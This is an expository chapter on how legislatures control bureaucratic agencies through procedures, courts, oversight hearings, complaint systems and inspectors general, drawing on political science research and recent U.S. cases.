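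Delay gives politicians and their constituents time to intervene. Some provisions of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act require formal rulemaking, which adds a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination to the usual notice and comments. The Food and Drug Administration needed more than ten years to settle whether peanut butter had to be 90% peanuts, as it proposed, or only 87%, as manufacturers wanted. McCubbins and colleagues accept that delay hurts everyone but think politicians put up with it because it protects their agreements. They note that Congress kept declining to simplify these procedures even though official reports repeatedly urged it to.

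### Control without attention

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in 1987 that procedures can keep an agency close to the wishes of the coalition that created it even if no legislator monitors the agency or knows what it is doing. Officials have to respond to the groups that the procedures favor, because those groups can supply evidence, object and sue. Constituents and courts then bear some of the cost of enforcement, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast point out in a passage quoted in Wikisum's *Administrative procedures as instruments of political control*.

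The 1989 article calls this an "autopilot". The agency's structure should recreate the political pressures that existed when the law passed and give an advantage to the groups the coalition wanted to favour. If those groups later want something different, the agency should follow them without new legislation. For example, if drug companies decide that stricter testing would improve public trust in their products, they can submit evidence for stricter rules, and the agency can adopt those rules without a vote in Congress.

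A favoured group can come to want things the coalition never agreed to. If dairy farmers come to want prices far above those that Congress had in mind in 1937, the same procedures may help them get those prices. McCubbins and colleagues count such drift as a failure only if it harms the constituents of someone in the original coalition, and they expect politicians to follow their constituents anyway.

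This is a looser standard than fidelity to the original bargain. If an agency extended its power well beyond its statute and the favoured groups approved, they would have no reason to use their procedural rights against it. Deck-stacking is therefore better at stopping an agency from betraying its intended beneficiaries than at stopping mandate creep that benefits them. To stop that kind of creep, people outside the favoured groups need a way to object.

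### The price in expertise

Legislators delegate partly because the agency knows more than they do, so rules that restrict its choices may waste its knowledge. Wikisum's *Political control versus expertise*, a summary of Bawn's 1995 article, describes legislators as choosing between two kinds of uncertainty. Procedural uncertainty is doubt about what the agency will do, and technical uncertainty is doubt about which regulation would work best. Reducing one tends to increase the other. For instance, if a statute made a drug agency follow the votes of a panel of manufacturers, the agency's decisions would be easier to predict, but nobody could be as confident that the drugs were safe.

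Delegation can be worth the risk even when the legislature and the agency want different outcomes. Suppose the legislature wants an outcome of 0 on some scale. The outcome equals the rule plus an outside shock, which is equally likely to be 3 or −3, and only the agency learns the shock before setting the rule. If the legislature fixes the rule at 0 in the statute, it misses its target by 3 every time. If it lets an agency that wants an outcome of 2 set the rule, the agency offsets the shock and delivers 2 every time. The legislature then misses by only 2, so it does better to delegate. If the agency wanted an outcome of 4, the legislature would do better to write the rule itself.

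The legislature can improve on both options by forbidding any rule above 3. When the shock is −3, the agency wants a rule of 5 but can only set 3, so the outcome is 0, as the legislature wants. When the shock is 3, the agency sets a rule of −1 and gets the outcome it wants, 2. The average miss falls to 1.

| What the statute allows | Outcome if the shock is −3 | Outcome if the shock is 3 | Average miss |
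|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed at 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Any rule | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Any rule up to 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Any rule up to 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

A cap at 3 works this well only because the legislature knows how large the shocks can be. After an unforeseen shock of −8, the cap would leave the outcome at −5, while an unrestricted agency would still produce an outcome of 2.

In this calculation, larger shocks make delegation more attractive and wider disagreement makes it less so. Epstein and O'Halloran use this to explain why Congress delegates more on technical subjects and less under a president of the other party.

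Procedures can also bring in knowledge that the agency lacks. In 1999, Rui de Figueiredo, Pablo Spiller and Santiago Urbiztondo developed an informational account of administrative procedures, in which interest groups matter for their knowledge as well as their preferences. A procedure that stacks the deck by discouraging opponents from taking part also deprives the agency of their evidence, including evidence that the favoured group would not volunteer.

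### Binding the agency and binding later majorities

In a reply to the 1989 article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle examined the conflict between guarding against agency drift and guarding against coalition drift. Annual budgets, frequent renewals and close committee supervision help limit agency drift but worsen coalition drift. Insulating the agency from Congress has the opposite effects.

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to protect borrowers and other customers of financial companies, it insulated the bureau from annual budget votes. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap. This prevents a Congress that dislikes the bureau from cutting off its money just by refusing to pass a budget, but it also means Congress can't threaten to do so when it thinks the bureau has exceeded its mandate. Congress can still lower the cap by law,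 and in 2025, when one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, it cut the cap by almost half.

Procedures seem to offer a partial escape from the conflict. A burden of proof restricts the agency and stays in force after an election unless all the veto holders agree to change it. The reversal problem then helps the coalition, because a later House majority that wants a different burden may face a veto from the Senate or the President. But the same vetoes can keep a procedure in place after it becomes obsolete. If new science makes an old test useless, whichever interest benefits from the test will try to find a veto holder to protect it.

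### Opponents also write the procedures

McCubbins and colleagues describe procedures as a coalition's means of protecting its agreement. In the same year, Terry Moe objected that the losing side often helps to write them. In his account, neither side is trying to design an agency that works well. Opponents of a new agency may be too weak to prevent its creation but strong enough to demand concessions, and they have good reason to ask for procedures that make it fail. Its supporters fear that these opponents will win a later election, so they burden the agency with detailed rules to protect it from future political control.

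The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, for example, generally required the new commission to invite outsiders, including companies that made the product, to offer to develop a safety standard before it could write one. Congress abandoned the arrangement in 1981.

Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, similarly describes many of the procedures that Congress adds to the basic ones as bones thrown to the losers, who hope the added steps will prevent the agency from doing very much. ("McNollgast" is the joint name that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast adopted.)

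If Moe and Asimow are right, we cannot infer from a statute's procedures whom the coalition meant to help. The 1989 article partly allows for this, because it treats a statute as a bargain in which each side obtains protections, and its history of the Clean Air Act shows the House and Senate proposing procedures for different constituents. But this makes the theory hard to test, because almost any procedure helps somebody, and somebody in the coalition, or somebody it had to placate, will usually have wanted it. To test the theory fairly, a researcher would have to name the intended beneficiaries beforehand and then check whether the agency favoured them. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, a study of Medicare fees, Balla found that the agency did not favour the intended beneficiaries.

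Asimow's main doubts concern the Administrative Procedure Act itself. The act gives groups that opposed the original statute the same right to comment as groups that supported it. If it favours anyone, it favours the groups that are best organised when the agency proposes its rule, and those groups may have lost the original vote. When they complain to Congress, the legislators who respond are the ones in office at the time, not the coalition that passed the law. Asimow also finds no sign in the legislative history that Congress intended the procedures as a means of oversight. This is weak evidence, since legislators might well keep such a motive to themselves. Equal access is a serious problem for the claim that ordinary notice and comment stacks the deck in favour of the original coalition, but a much smaller problem for the same claim about specific provisions such as burdens of proof.

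He also questions whether there is always an agreement to protect. In the example above, the House, Senate and President had agreed on 5. But legislators who cannot agree sometimes pass a vague statute and leave the agency to resolve the dispute. The agency then has no agreed policy to drift from, and procedures can only determine which side has the advantage when the agency takes up the dispute.

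Asimow worries even more about the burden of procedures. He thinks notice and comment already strikes a reasonable balance between accurate rules, low costs and fairness to the people affected. Someone who took the theory of deck-stacking as advice would keep adding requirements. These might include scientific panels, cost-benefit analyses, approval by other agencies, public hearings with cross-examination, and a detailed answer to every comment, without which a court could reverse the rule. All of these could alert legislators to a departure from the original bargain, but they would also slow down rules that the coalition wanted. Asimow urges Congress not to keep adding them.

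A procedure can fail to stop rules that depart from an agency's mandate, and it can deter proper ones. Suppose an agency proposes 100 rules, ten of which depart from its mandate. A new requirement stops eight of those ten but also causes the agency to give up on 20 of the 90 proper rules. The requirement is worthwhile only if a rule outside the mandate does more than two and a half times as much harm as a proper rule does good. The theory of political control deals more with the eight successes than with the 20 abandoned rules, whose intended beneficiaries may never learn what they lost.

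### What the courts add and take away

Procedures steer an agency only if somebody enforces them, and judges do most of the enforcing. Alan Wiseman and John Wright argue that two Supreme Court rulings in the 1980s changed how far legislators could rely on procedures to control agencies.

The 1983 ruling, usually known as *State Farm*, concerned the same agency that later stalled over tyres. A new administration had revoked a rule requiring car makers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency explained that most makers would choose belts that drivers could detach and leave unused. The Court replied that this was no reason to give up on airbags too, and ruled the decision arbitrary. Since then an agency has had to show that it considered the important evidence and the obvious alternatives, even when it repeals a rule.

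It is harder to steer an agency through political pressure alone when officials must justify their decisions in court. A stacked deck is supposed to make officials follow the favoured groups, but those groups' wishes are not normally a reason that will satisfy a court. Officials must point to evidence, and the other side can submit evidence too. Tools that specify what the evidence has to show are less vulnerable to this problem. If the statute makes the manufacturer prove that a drug is safe, for example, lack of proof is a good reason for the agency to reject it.

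In *Chevron* (1984) the Court told judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Suppose the statute in the earlier example could mean anything from 4 to 7. If the agency moved to 7, the courts would accept its reading as reasonable, and the President would veto any correction by Congress. Under a later president who preferred lax regulation, the agency could move to 4 without any change in the law. *Chevron* let agencies drift further without breaking any rule that a court would enforce.

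In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's opinion. If a court decides that a different reading is best, the agency can no longer enforce its own by pointing to an ambiguity.

This removes much of the problem that *Chevron* created for legislators who want their bargain to last, although it leaves *State Farm* in place. It does not give them control, because a statute can still grant an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "appropriate" limits. Courts then mainly check that the agency stays within the grant and gives good reasons. Judges may also adopt a reading that the coalition never intended. McCubbins and colleagues pointed out that a court is as hard to correct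 as an agency. If judges decide that the statute in the example means 7, the President will veto any attempt to restore 5.

*Loper Bright* also weakens the autopilot. If the favoured groups change their minds, an agency can still follow them on questions of fact and on matters the statute leaves to its discretion, but it can no longer adopt a new reading of an ambiguous phrase unless a court agrees that the reading is the best one.

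### Agencies that the President can direct

Congress long protected some agencies from the White House by putting them under boards whose members served fixed terms and whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. Federal Trade Commissioners, for example, have seven-year terms. McCubbins and colleagues thought Congress had good reason to care about such structures, because a president who can dismiss an agency's head can change its policy without asking the House or Senate.

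In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not allege any of the grounds for dismissal listed in the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise it must be removable at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the commission's members from such dismissals.

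The majority did not accept that such agencies had been independent in any useful sense, observing that freedom from presidential oversight often led to "increased subservience to congressional direction". If so, commissioners' job security helped Congress control these agencies, and the ruling has removed that help. In the example, a president who prefers 8 can now order the agency to move from 5 to 8, dismiss commissioners who refuse, and veto any law reversing the change.

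The ruling directly concerns only the Federal Trade Commission, but dozens of other agencies have similar protections. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) repeats the dissent's list of those now in doubt, which includes the regulators of nuclear power, consumer products and securities. Lawyers differ on how firmly the Court has exempted the Federal Reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court upheld the job security of Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. National Law Review says the Court left room to uphold it without definitively resolving the question. The majority in *Slaughter* did not settle the position of more junior officials.

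Congress could respond by taking back some of the power it has delegated. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, warned that this might need enough votes to override a veto, since a president would probably refuse to sign away regulatory power. This is the reversal problem on a larger scale, because Congress gave these agencies broad powers on the understanding that their members would have some independence, and it cannot easily withdraw them now that the independence has gone.

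The decision leaves general procedural rules in place. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of generally applicable rules about how agencies work, such as those in the Administrative Procedure Act. The Service suggests that Congress could also set a quorum for a commission, which would let the Senate block action by declining to confirm new members. Or Congress could require more than a bare majority vote, so that at least one member from the other party had to agree.

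Congress would have to draft a voting rule of this kind carefully. If it counted only sitting members, a president could dismiss the opposing members, and the remaining allies could then vote unanimously. The Federal Trade Commission had only two members after the dismissals in 2025, both Republicans. If the rule counted all five seats, those two could not act alone, but this would suit a president who wanted the commission to do nothing.

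Most of the tools described here are better at stopping an agency than at making it act. Disclosure, delay, extra evidence and vetoes all make it harder to issue a new rule, and none would have made the tyre agency act sooner. To force action, Congress has to set deadlines and let people sue when the agency misses them, or put the burden of proof on companies so that no product can be sold until the agency has done its work. *State Farm* helps by requiring an agency to justify repealing a rule, but an agency that keeps the rule and quietly stops enforcing it will seldom have to explain itself to a court.

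## What the records show about hearings, inspections and complaints

In the 1980s the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that sues employers for discrimination, sharply reduced its enforcement after an appointee of President Reagan took over its legal office. Neither the law nor the commission's rules had changed, so a court had little to review. A congressional committee could still ask officials why they were bringing fewer suits. *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2016) uses this case to explain why legislators hold hearings on matters they could in theory settle by statute. A hearing needs no votes from the minority party and no presidential signature, but it cannot force an agency to act. Until recently, political scientists had counted hearings far more often than they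 had measured their effects.

### How much oversight there is, and what prompts it

MacDonald and McGrath added up the days that all the committees in each chamber of Congress spent on oversight hearings between 1947 and 2010. The average was 292 days a year per chamber, with a low of 11 and a high of 926. The political scientist Joel Aberbach found that committees spent about four times as many days on oversight in 1983 as in 1961. He attributed the growth to larger committee staffs and to divided government, in which the president's party does not control all of Congress. Divided government makes laws harder to pass, which gives members more reason to investigate.

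McCubbins and Schwartz predicted that legislators would prefer fire alarms to police patrols. Steven Balla and Christopher Deering tested this in 2013 by sorting committee hearings into the two kinds, and found more patrol hearings than alarm hearings. The legal scholar Jack Beermann had also observed that much oversight follows no particular complaint.

Feinstein provides further evidence about where committees get their subjects. House committees held 5,202 oversight hearings between 1991 and 2012. For 4,801 of them, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, or the editorial page of the *New York Times* or *Wall Street Journal* had criticised the agency on the same subject in the previous twelve months. Most of the criticisms in his collection came from inspectors general. He does not claim that legislators took their ideas from these sources. But if auditors have already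 examined a subject, a hearing on it looks more like the end of a patrol than a reply to an angry constituent. (The line is not sharp, because inspectors general also run hotlines and some of their audits begin with a tip.)

Hearing records, however, are a poor source of evidence on fire-alarm oversight. In the 1984 argument, agencies, courts or letters from members of Congress settle most complaints without a congressional hearing. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill 2025) draws on 34,419 contacts between members of Congress and eleven agencies over ten years. That is an average of more than 300 contacts per agency per year, whereas the House held about 240 oversight hearings a year on the entire executive branch. Earlier research found that the interests of constituents and districts prompted most such contacts.

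A letter takes much less work than a hearing. A former committee staff director told MacDonald and McGrath that each hour of a hearing took perhaps a hundred hours of staff time. So the two counts can't show which kind of oversight receives more effort, but they do suggest that McCubbins and Schwartz were wrong about committee hearings and may well have been right about how individual members spend their time.

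Much of the remaining oversight also takes place outside hearings. Selin and Grace Moore obtained a list of the 6,248 documents that the Government Accountability Office sent to the main oversight committee of each chamber between 1999 and 2021. Some praised the agency concerned. The House committee received 586 in 1999 and 2000 but 153 in 2015 and 2016, so this kind of patrol seems to have declined even though hearings remained common.

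Selin and Moore also describe an investigation that a count of hearings would miss. In 2019 journalists revealed that border agents had been sharing jokes about migrants' deaths in a secret Facebook group. Staff of the House committee read the posts and the agency's emails, used reports by the agency's inspector general, and concluded two years later that the agency had known about the group and had punished misconduct leniently. The committee published a report without holding a hearing. One former congressional staffer told Selin and Moore that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics." The inquiry began with outside reports, as in fire-alarm oversight, but the staff then examined the evidence themselves, as in police-patrol oversight.

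Politics affects the timing of hearings. MacDonald and McGrath find more hearings under divided government, as earlier researchers had. They also find an increase just after divided government ends, when the party that controls a chamber has gained the presidency too. In those first two years, a chamber holds about 85 more days of hearings a year than it does later under the same party's control. The increase is larger if the other party had held the White House for a long time. Their model predicts about 450 days of hearings a year in the House after four years of an opposing president, and more than 625 after twelve.

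MacDonald and McGrath argue that committees hold bursts of hearings under a friendly new administration so that its appointees will undo what the last president's appointees did. As evidence, they find that committees concentrate during these bursts on agencies whose outlook is close to their own and which are therefore likely to cooperate. They acknowledge that they measured hearings, not changes in policy.

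If they are right, much oversight is meant to make an agency follow the present majority rather than to correct agency drift. That majority may or may not want what the coalition that passed the statute agreed to. When Democrats gained the presidency in 1993, a committee that pressed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to sue more employers could claim to be restoring the original bargain. Another committee could use the same methods to push an agency away from its statute, and the number of hearings would rise in both cases.

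### Two studies of what hearings achieve

The tyre agency's case shows why it is hard to measure the effect of a hearing. In January 2002 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the agency for several failings, and a House subcommittee held its hearing the next month. Feinstein follows four of those failings.

| Failing | Did legislators raise it at the hearing? | What happened next |
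|---|---|---|
| Accident database behind schedule | Yes | The agency completed the first phase that year |
| Rule on tyre-pressure warnings overdue | Yes | The rule was still unfinished in September 2004 |
| Analysts did not check one another's work | No | The agency fixed the problem anyway |
| Costs over budget | No | The overruns continued |

The agency did what legislators wanted on one of the two failings they raised, and it also fixed one of the two they ignored. These equal counts could hide an effect of the hearing, because it is much easier to have a handful of analysts check one another's work than to write a technical rule that car makers will fight.

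Feinstein gathered 14,431 criticisms of agencies from 1991 to 2012, which he calls infractions, and sorted them by agency and by 42 subjects, such as grants to states or leniency towards a regulated industry. For each, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on that agency and subject within a year, and whether the agency was criticized again on the same subject in the year after that. He then paired each infraction that received a hearing with one that did not, on the same subject and from the same two-year Congress. He matched the pairs as closely as possible on the agency's function, the amount of press criticism, and the political distance between agency, committee and chamber.

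Infractions recurred 33.3% of the time when Congress held a hearing on them and 40.9% of the time when it did not. Feinstein reports this as an 18.5% reduction. The absolute difference is about 7.6 percentage points, so Congress would have to hold hearings on about thirteen infractions to prevent one from recurring. For the most politically contested subjects, the estimated reduction was 14.6%, but the margin of error included zero.

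Pairing can remove only measured differences, and Feinstein acknowledges that he could not measure how much an infraction mattered to donors or whether it was a legislator's pet cause. The resulting bias would make hearings look more effective than they are if committees favoured problems that agencies were about to fix, which would let members claim the credit, and less effective if committees favoured the problems that were hardest to fix.

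His measure of recurrence is a bigger worry. If an inspector criticises an agency for leniency over tyres one year and over airbags the next, the method counts a recurrence, although these are different problems. It also treats the tyre problem as fixed if the inspector audits something else because they think Congress has heard enough about tyres. Inspectors choose many of their own subjects, so a hearing might change what they write about without changing the agency.

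Ban and Hill avoided this difficulty by studying improper payments, a failing that agencies measure in dollars. A payment is improper if, under the law or a contract, the agency should not have made it or made it in the wrong amount. Examples include unemployment benefits paid to a fraudster and Medicare payments for unnecessary treatment. Improper payments came to $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year, though agencies eventually recover about half of the money. Through a 2002 law, Congress in effect required agencies to patrol themselves by checking samples of past payments in programmes at risk and reporting the percentage that was improper.

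Members of both parties and successive presidents have wanted fewer improper payments, so an agency cannot use a common excuse for weak oversight, that its overseers gave it conflicting orders.

Using data from 2000 to 2021, Ban and Hill compared agencies whose officials had testified about improper payments with agencies whose officials had not. They looked at changes within each agency, because some agencies have much harder jobs than others. The Treasury's improper payment rate is around 20%, largely because tax officials struggle to verify claims for a tax credit for low earners. They also removed the effects of anything that affected all agencies in the same year, such as a new statute.

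This method assumes that without the hearings the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel. Committees do not choose witnesses at random, and if they summoned agencies in an unusually bad year, the rates might have fallen back anyway. Ban and Hill checked whether a rising rate made a hearing more likely and found no sign that it did. An agency also measures its errors at least a year after making the payments, so its practices may have changed by the time Congress hears about the errors. These points make a strong selection effect less likely, though Ban and Hill accept that they cannot rule one out.

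Ban and Hill's main estimate is that an agency's improper payment rate falls by about 0.1 percentage points for each year after a hearing. For individual programmes the figure is 0.17 points. The federal highway construction programme paid out $49 billion in 2021, of which $697 million was improper. A fall of 0.2 points would cut the improper payments by $99 million, to about $600 million. In the year of the hearing, the reported rate tends to rise, although the estimate is very imprecise. Ban and Hill think this is because agencies are looking harder for errors, not because they are behaving worse.

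There was no improvement across the government. The average rate for programmes that had to audit their payments rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, although Congress had held about 80 hearings and passed several statutes on the subject since 2003. Part of this rise may come from changes in which programmes had to report, but Ban and Hill found no lasting decline even after allowing for those changes.

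They tried other ways of estimating the effect, and the answers differ more than their conclusion suggests.

| Assumption or method | Estimated effect of a hearing on the improper-payment rate |
|---|---|
| The rate falls steadily in the years after a hearing | Down 0.1 points a year for agencies, 0.17 for programmes |
| The rate shifts to a new level after a hearing | Down 1.5 points on average |
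| Leave out comparisons with agencies that have already had a hearing | No substantial effect, with a wide margin of error |

A fall of 1.5 points would be a quarter of the 2021 average, which is not small. However, the first two methods can mistake the delayed effect of an old hearing for an ordinary trend, a known flaw that the third method corrects. Ban and Hill reasonably prefer the steady decline because agencies say that reforms take years to work, but the records are also consistent with a hearing having no effect or a fairly large one.

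The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose 6% of an agency's payments are improper, and an inspector traces 0.3 percentage points of this to the agency's failure to check names against death records. A committee holds a hearing and the agency introduces the check. If the inspector has no further criticisms, the result is a complete success by Feinstein's measure and a fall from 6% to 5.7% by Ban and Hill's. Hearings may be fairly good at getting an agency to fix a specific fault but much less useful against a problem with many causes, some of which contractors and applicants control.

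Both studies also measure the effect of one more hearing on agencies that already know Congress could summon them. If that threat alone keeps agencies careful, as Feinstein suggests it may, then agencies without hearings also behave better than they otherwise would, and both studies understate the effect of oversight. Comparing American agencies with each other cannot show how they would behave if Congress lost the power to summon them.

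### Complaints against the police

People rarely complain to Congress about improper payments. Of the 34,419 contacts in the collection that Ban and Hill used, 80 concerned payment problems. This fits the idea that people who receive too much money keep quiet, but it is not a full test because the eleven agencies did not include the biggest spenders. To see what complaints can do, we need to look at an agency whose mistakes harm people who notice the harm.

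Some police departments have changed how they handle complaints, which lets researchers compare officers' behaviour before and after. In the late 1990s investigators discovered that members of an anti-gang unit in the Rampart area of Los Angeles had beaten and framed suspects. Courts later threw out more than a hundred convictions. In 1998 the police department began recording and investigating complaints that supervisors would once have dismissed. Recorded complaints rose, and officers who received one were much more likely to be disciplined.

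Canice Prendergast's model of one-sided complaints predicts that officials will avoid whatever provokes complaints. He estimates that the officers' arrests then fell by about 40% relative to reported crimes. Officers stayed in their cars to avoid giving anyone a reason to complain, a new style of policing they called "drive and wave". Arrests recovered after the department relaxed its treatment of complaints at the end of 2002.

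Because arrests rose again when the rules changed, this is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. Low morale after the scandal could explain why arrests fell, but it less easily explains why they recovered. However, in late 2002 the department got a new chief who favoured more active policing, and he might have increased arrests under any complaints system.

Whether a drop in arrests is bad depends partly on which arrests officers stop making. Suppose they used to make 100 arrests, ten of them unjustified, and now make 60. If the 40 they no longer make include all ten unjustified ones, the city has lost 30 justified arrests to prevent ten unjustified ones, and some residents would accept that. If officers cut justified and unjustified arrests at the same rate, six of the remaining 60 are unjustified, and an arrested person is as likely as before to be innocent.

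The number of complaints alone does not show whether police misconduct has risen or fallen. When a department starts recording complaints it used to ignore, the total rises even if officers behave better. The total may also fall when officers make fewer arrests, because they meet fewer people who could complain, even if they treat each person exactly as before. A researcher would need a measure of misconduct that does not depend on complaints, such as an independent check of a random sample of arrests.

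Bocar Ba studied how making it harder to complain about the police affected complaints in Chicago. From 2004 until a 2021 act removed the rule, Illinois generally required people to support complaints against police officers with a sworn statement. In Chicago, this usually meant travelling to the investigators' office. Ba compared people who lived at different distances from the office, and used its move to another part of the city to separate the effect of travel from other differences between neighbourhoods. People who had to travel further were less likely to complete their complaints.

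The oath may have discouraged some liars, but a long bus journey to the office deters honest people as easily as dishonest ones. The journey also distorts the records, because officers who work far from the office will appear to behave better than those who work nearby. An overseer who used complaint totals to choose which districts to inspect would send inspectors to the wrong places.

Ba and Roman Rivera later asked whether stricter oversight always makes officers less active. In Los Angeles the new rules coincided with the scandal, so their effects are hard to separate. In Chicago, Ba and Rivera studied a period when officers learned that their disciplinary records might become public, before the city's next major scandal. Complaints fell without a noticeable fall in police activity or rise in crime. In late 2015 the city released a video of an officer shooting a teenager, Laquan McDonald,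 and after that police activity did fall and crime rose.

This weakens the view that officers can avoid complaints only by doing less work, since some apparently avoided them by behaving better. But besides their timing, the Chicago disclosures and the Los Angeles reforms differed in how officers could expect new complaints to be handled. A Chicago officer whose old record might appear in a newspaper could still expect a fair hearing, while a Los Angeles officer could face a long investigation over a complaint with no merit. Officers have less reason to cut back on work if they believe that only misconduct will get them into trouble.

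Checking complaints also depends on records that the police keep themselves. According to Cook and Fortunato, American police forces often fail to report important data, including how many people their officers kill. They argue that this is partly because many local councils lack the means to oversee the police, and that state legislatures with enough money and staff may be able to make forces disclose more. If so, a legislature that relies on complaints still needs staff to obtain the records needed to check them.

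### Whose complaints get an answer

Members of Congress receive far more complaints and reports than they have time to deal with. In *What Happens After the Alarm*, Hall and Miler asked why some legislators take up an alarm and others do not, and interviewed lobbyists who had worked on an Environmental Protection Agency plan to revise its air quality standards. In their account, lobbyists keep working after the alarm sounds because intervening in a technical rule takes expertise and staff time, which interest groups supply to legislators who already agree with them. A lobbyist might explain the science to a member's staff or suggest questions for a hearing.

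Hall and Miler call this help a subsidy. It lets a sympathetic member do more oversight than the office could manage alone, without anyone having to change the member's mind. As a result, two equally serious violations can receive very different amounts of attention. If one harms an industry with twenty lobbyists and the other harms people who have none, both groups may have sympathetic members in Congress, but only the industry's will get help with oversight.

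Unorganised people sometimes succeed in getting Congress to investigate an agency. In 2020 a House subcommittee investigated the federal commission that approves natural gas pipelines, on behalf of landowners who objected to pipelines across their property. It found that the commission had granted more than 99.9% of applications. Selin and Moore use the case to illustrate the publicity that oversight can bring. The subcommittee's chairman issued press releases and a video. In a comment under the video, one viewer thanked him because people who had lost so much had at last been heard. McCubbins and Schwartz said legislators would seek such gratitude, but a member can earn it before the agency has changed any decision.

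An alarm can also fail because the responsible committee does not want to act. The subcommittee that questioned the tyre agency in 2002 also supervised the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but it held no hearings on the commission that year, even though consumer groups were complaining loudly. Feinstein argues that because only the full Congress can punish an agency, a committee that exposes a problem may prompt a law it likes even less than the problem. He therefore expects committees whose views differ from those of the whole chamber to hold fewer hearings, and finds that they do.

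Feinstein finds this partly reassuring because it limits how far an unrepresentative committee can control an agency, though people who complained to that committee will be less reassured. He proposes giving several committees power over the same agency, so that if one ignores a complaint, another may take it up. But there is evidence that Congress has less influence over agencies that answer to many committees. Adding committees may make it more likely that one of them responds to a complaint, but less likely that the agency then receives a clear instruction.

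### Inspectors whom the president can dismiss

Inspectors general supplied 11,970 (83%) of Feinstein's 14,431 infractions. Since 2010 the law has also required them to check every year whether their agencies follow the rules on improper payments. So the two main studies of congressional hearings both depend heavily on executive branch officials.

The president appoints the inspectors general of the major departments with the Senate's consent, and may also remove them. Congress has never required the president to prove misconduct first, but it does require 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed written reasons specific to the inspector. This procedure checks the president by giving legislators a month to object and reasons they can dispute.

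On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general by email, with immediate effect. The emails referred only to changing priorities. Less than three weeks later he dismissed the inspector general of the Agency for International Development. The day before, that inspector general's office had reported that the administration's cuts had put food aid at risk of spoiling and made it harder to track billions of dollars.

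Eight of the inspectors dismissed in January sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the president had plainly broken the law by dismissing them without the required notice and reasons, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that if she did, he could give notice and lawfully dismiss them a month later. The requirement therefore lacked a credible sanction. Its force had always come from the prospect that Congress would object during the 30-day notice period. Senators of both parties asked for an explanation, but Congress did not penalize the president for omitting the notice and reasons.

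*Trump v. Slaughter* makes it harder for Congress to give inspectors general stronger protection from dismissal. The ruling does not directly decide whether Congress may require notice of a dismissal, because the law on inspectors general lets the president choose the grounds. But if Congress allowed dismissal only for wrongdoing, a president could now argue that inspectors general exercise executive power and must be removable at will.

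Audits continued after the dismissals because most of the auditors remained, deputies took over, and statutes require much of the work every year. The greater danger is to the work that inspectors choose for themselves. An inspector who has seen a colleague lose a job the day after an awkward report has a reason to examine travel expenses instead of a programme the president favours. Inspectors could publish as many reports as before while avoiding the subjects on which Congress most needs them.

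If inspectors became nervous and reported fewer failings, the usual measures would not detect the change and might even improve. Suppose that agencies repeat 41 of every 100 failings the following year, and that inspectors used to report all 41 but now report only three-quarters of them. The records would show about 31. Recurrence would appear to have fallen by ten percentage points, more than the whole difference that Feinstein attributes to hearings, even though no agency had improved.

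Congress can use the Government Accountability Office instead of inspectors general. Only Congress, not the president, can remove its head, who serves a fifteen-year term. The office has to ask agencies for much of the information that an inspector general can get directly from inside the agency, and an administration that wants to hide something can be slow to answer. But its auditors have less reason than inspectors general to worry about the president's reaction, and the office must investigate when a committee asks. The House committee that received 586 of the office's documents in 1999 and 2000 could ask for that many again.

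## What the records show about procedural design

Deck-stacking is supposed to work even if inspectors lose their jobs and committees lose interest, because an agency's own procedures keep favouring the groups that the coalition wanted to help. Writers on the subject often treat three separate claims as one: that legislators choose procedures for political reasons, that procedures change who takes part in an agency's decisions, and that procedures change the decisions themselves. Evidence that legislators chose a procedure for political reasons does not show that it worked, because they might have gained nothing from it.

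### Air pollution, 1970 to 1977

McCubbins and colleagues illustrated their theory with air pollution. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency informal, flexible procedures with few required steps. The agency set national limits on pollution in the air, and each state wrote a plan for meeting them.

Some regions had air much cleaner than the limits required. The agency decided that the law allowed this air to get dirtier as long as it stayed within the limits. The Sierra Club sued, and in 1972 a federal judge ruled that the agency had to reject state plans that failed to protect clean air from significant deterioration. The Supreme Court divided equally on the case in 1973, which left the ruling in force. The judge had not defined "significant", so in 1974 the agency sorted clean areas into three classes. Almost any worsening counted as significant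 in the strictest class, while pollution could rise to the national limit in the loosest.

The ruling helped old industrial towns. A steelmaker thinking of moving from Ohio to Wyoming would now face rules for a new plant almost as demanding as those in Ohio. McCubbins and colleagues argue that the House liked this result and that the Senate and President Nixon did not. They infer the chambers' wishes partly from the membership of the committees in charge. In 1977, 22 of the 43 members of the House committee came from the industrial Northeast and Midwest, compared with two of the 15 on the Senate committee, where members from largely rural states had a majority.

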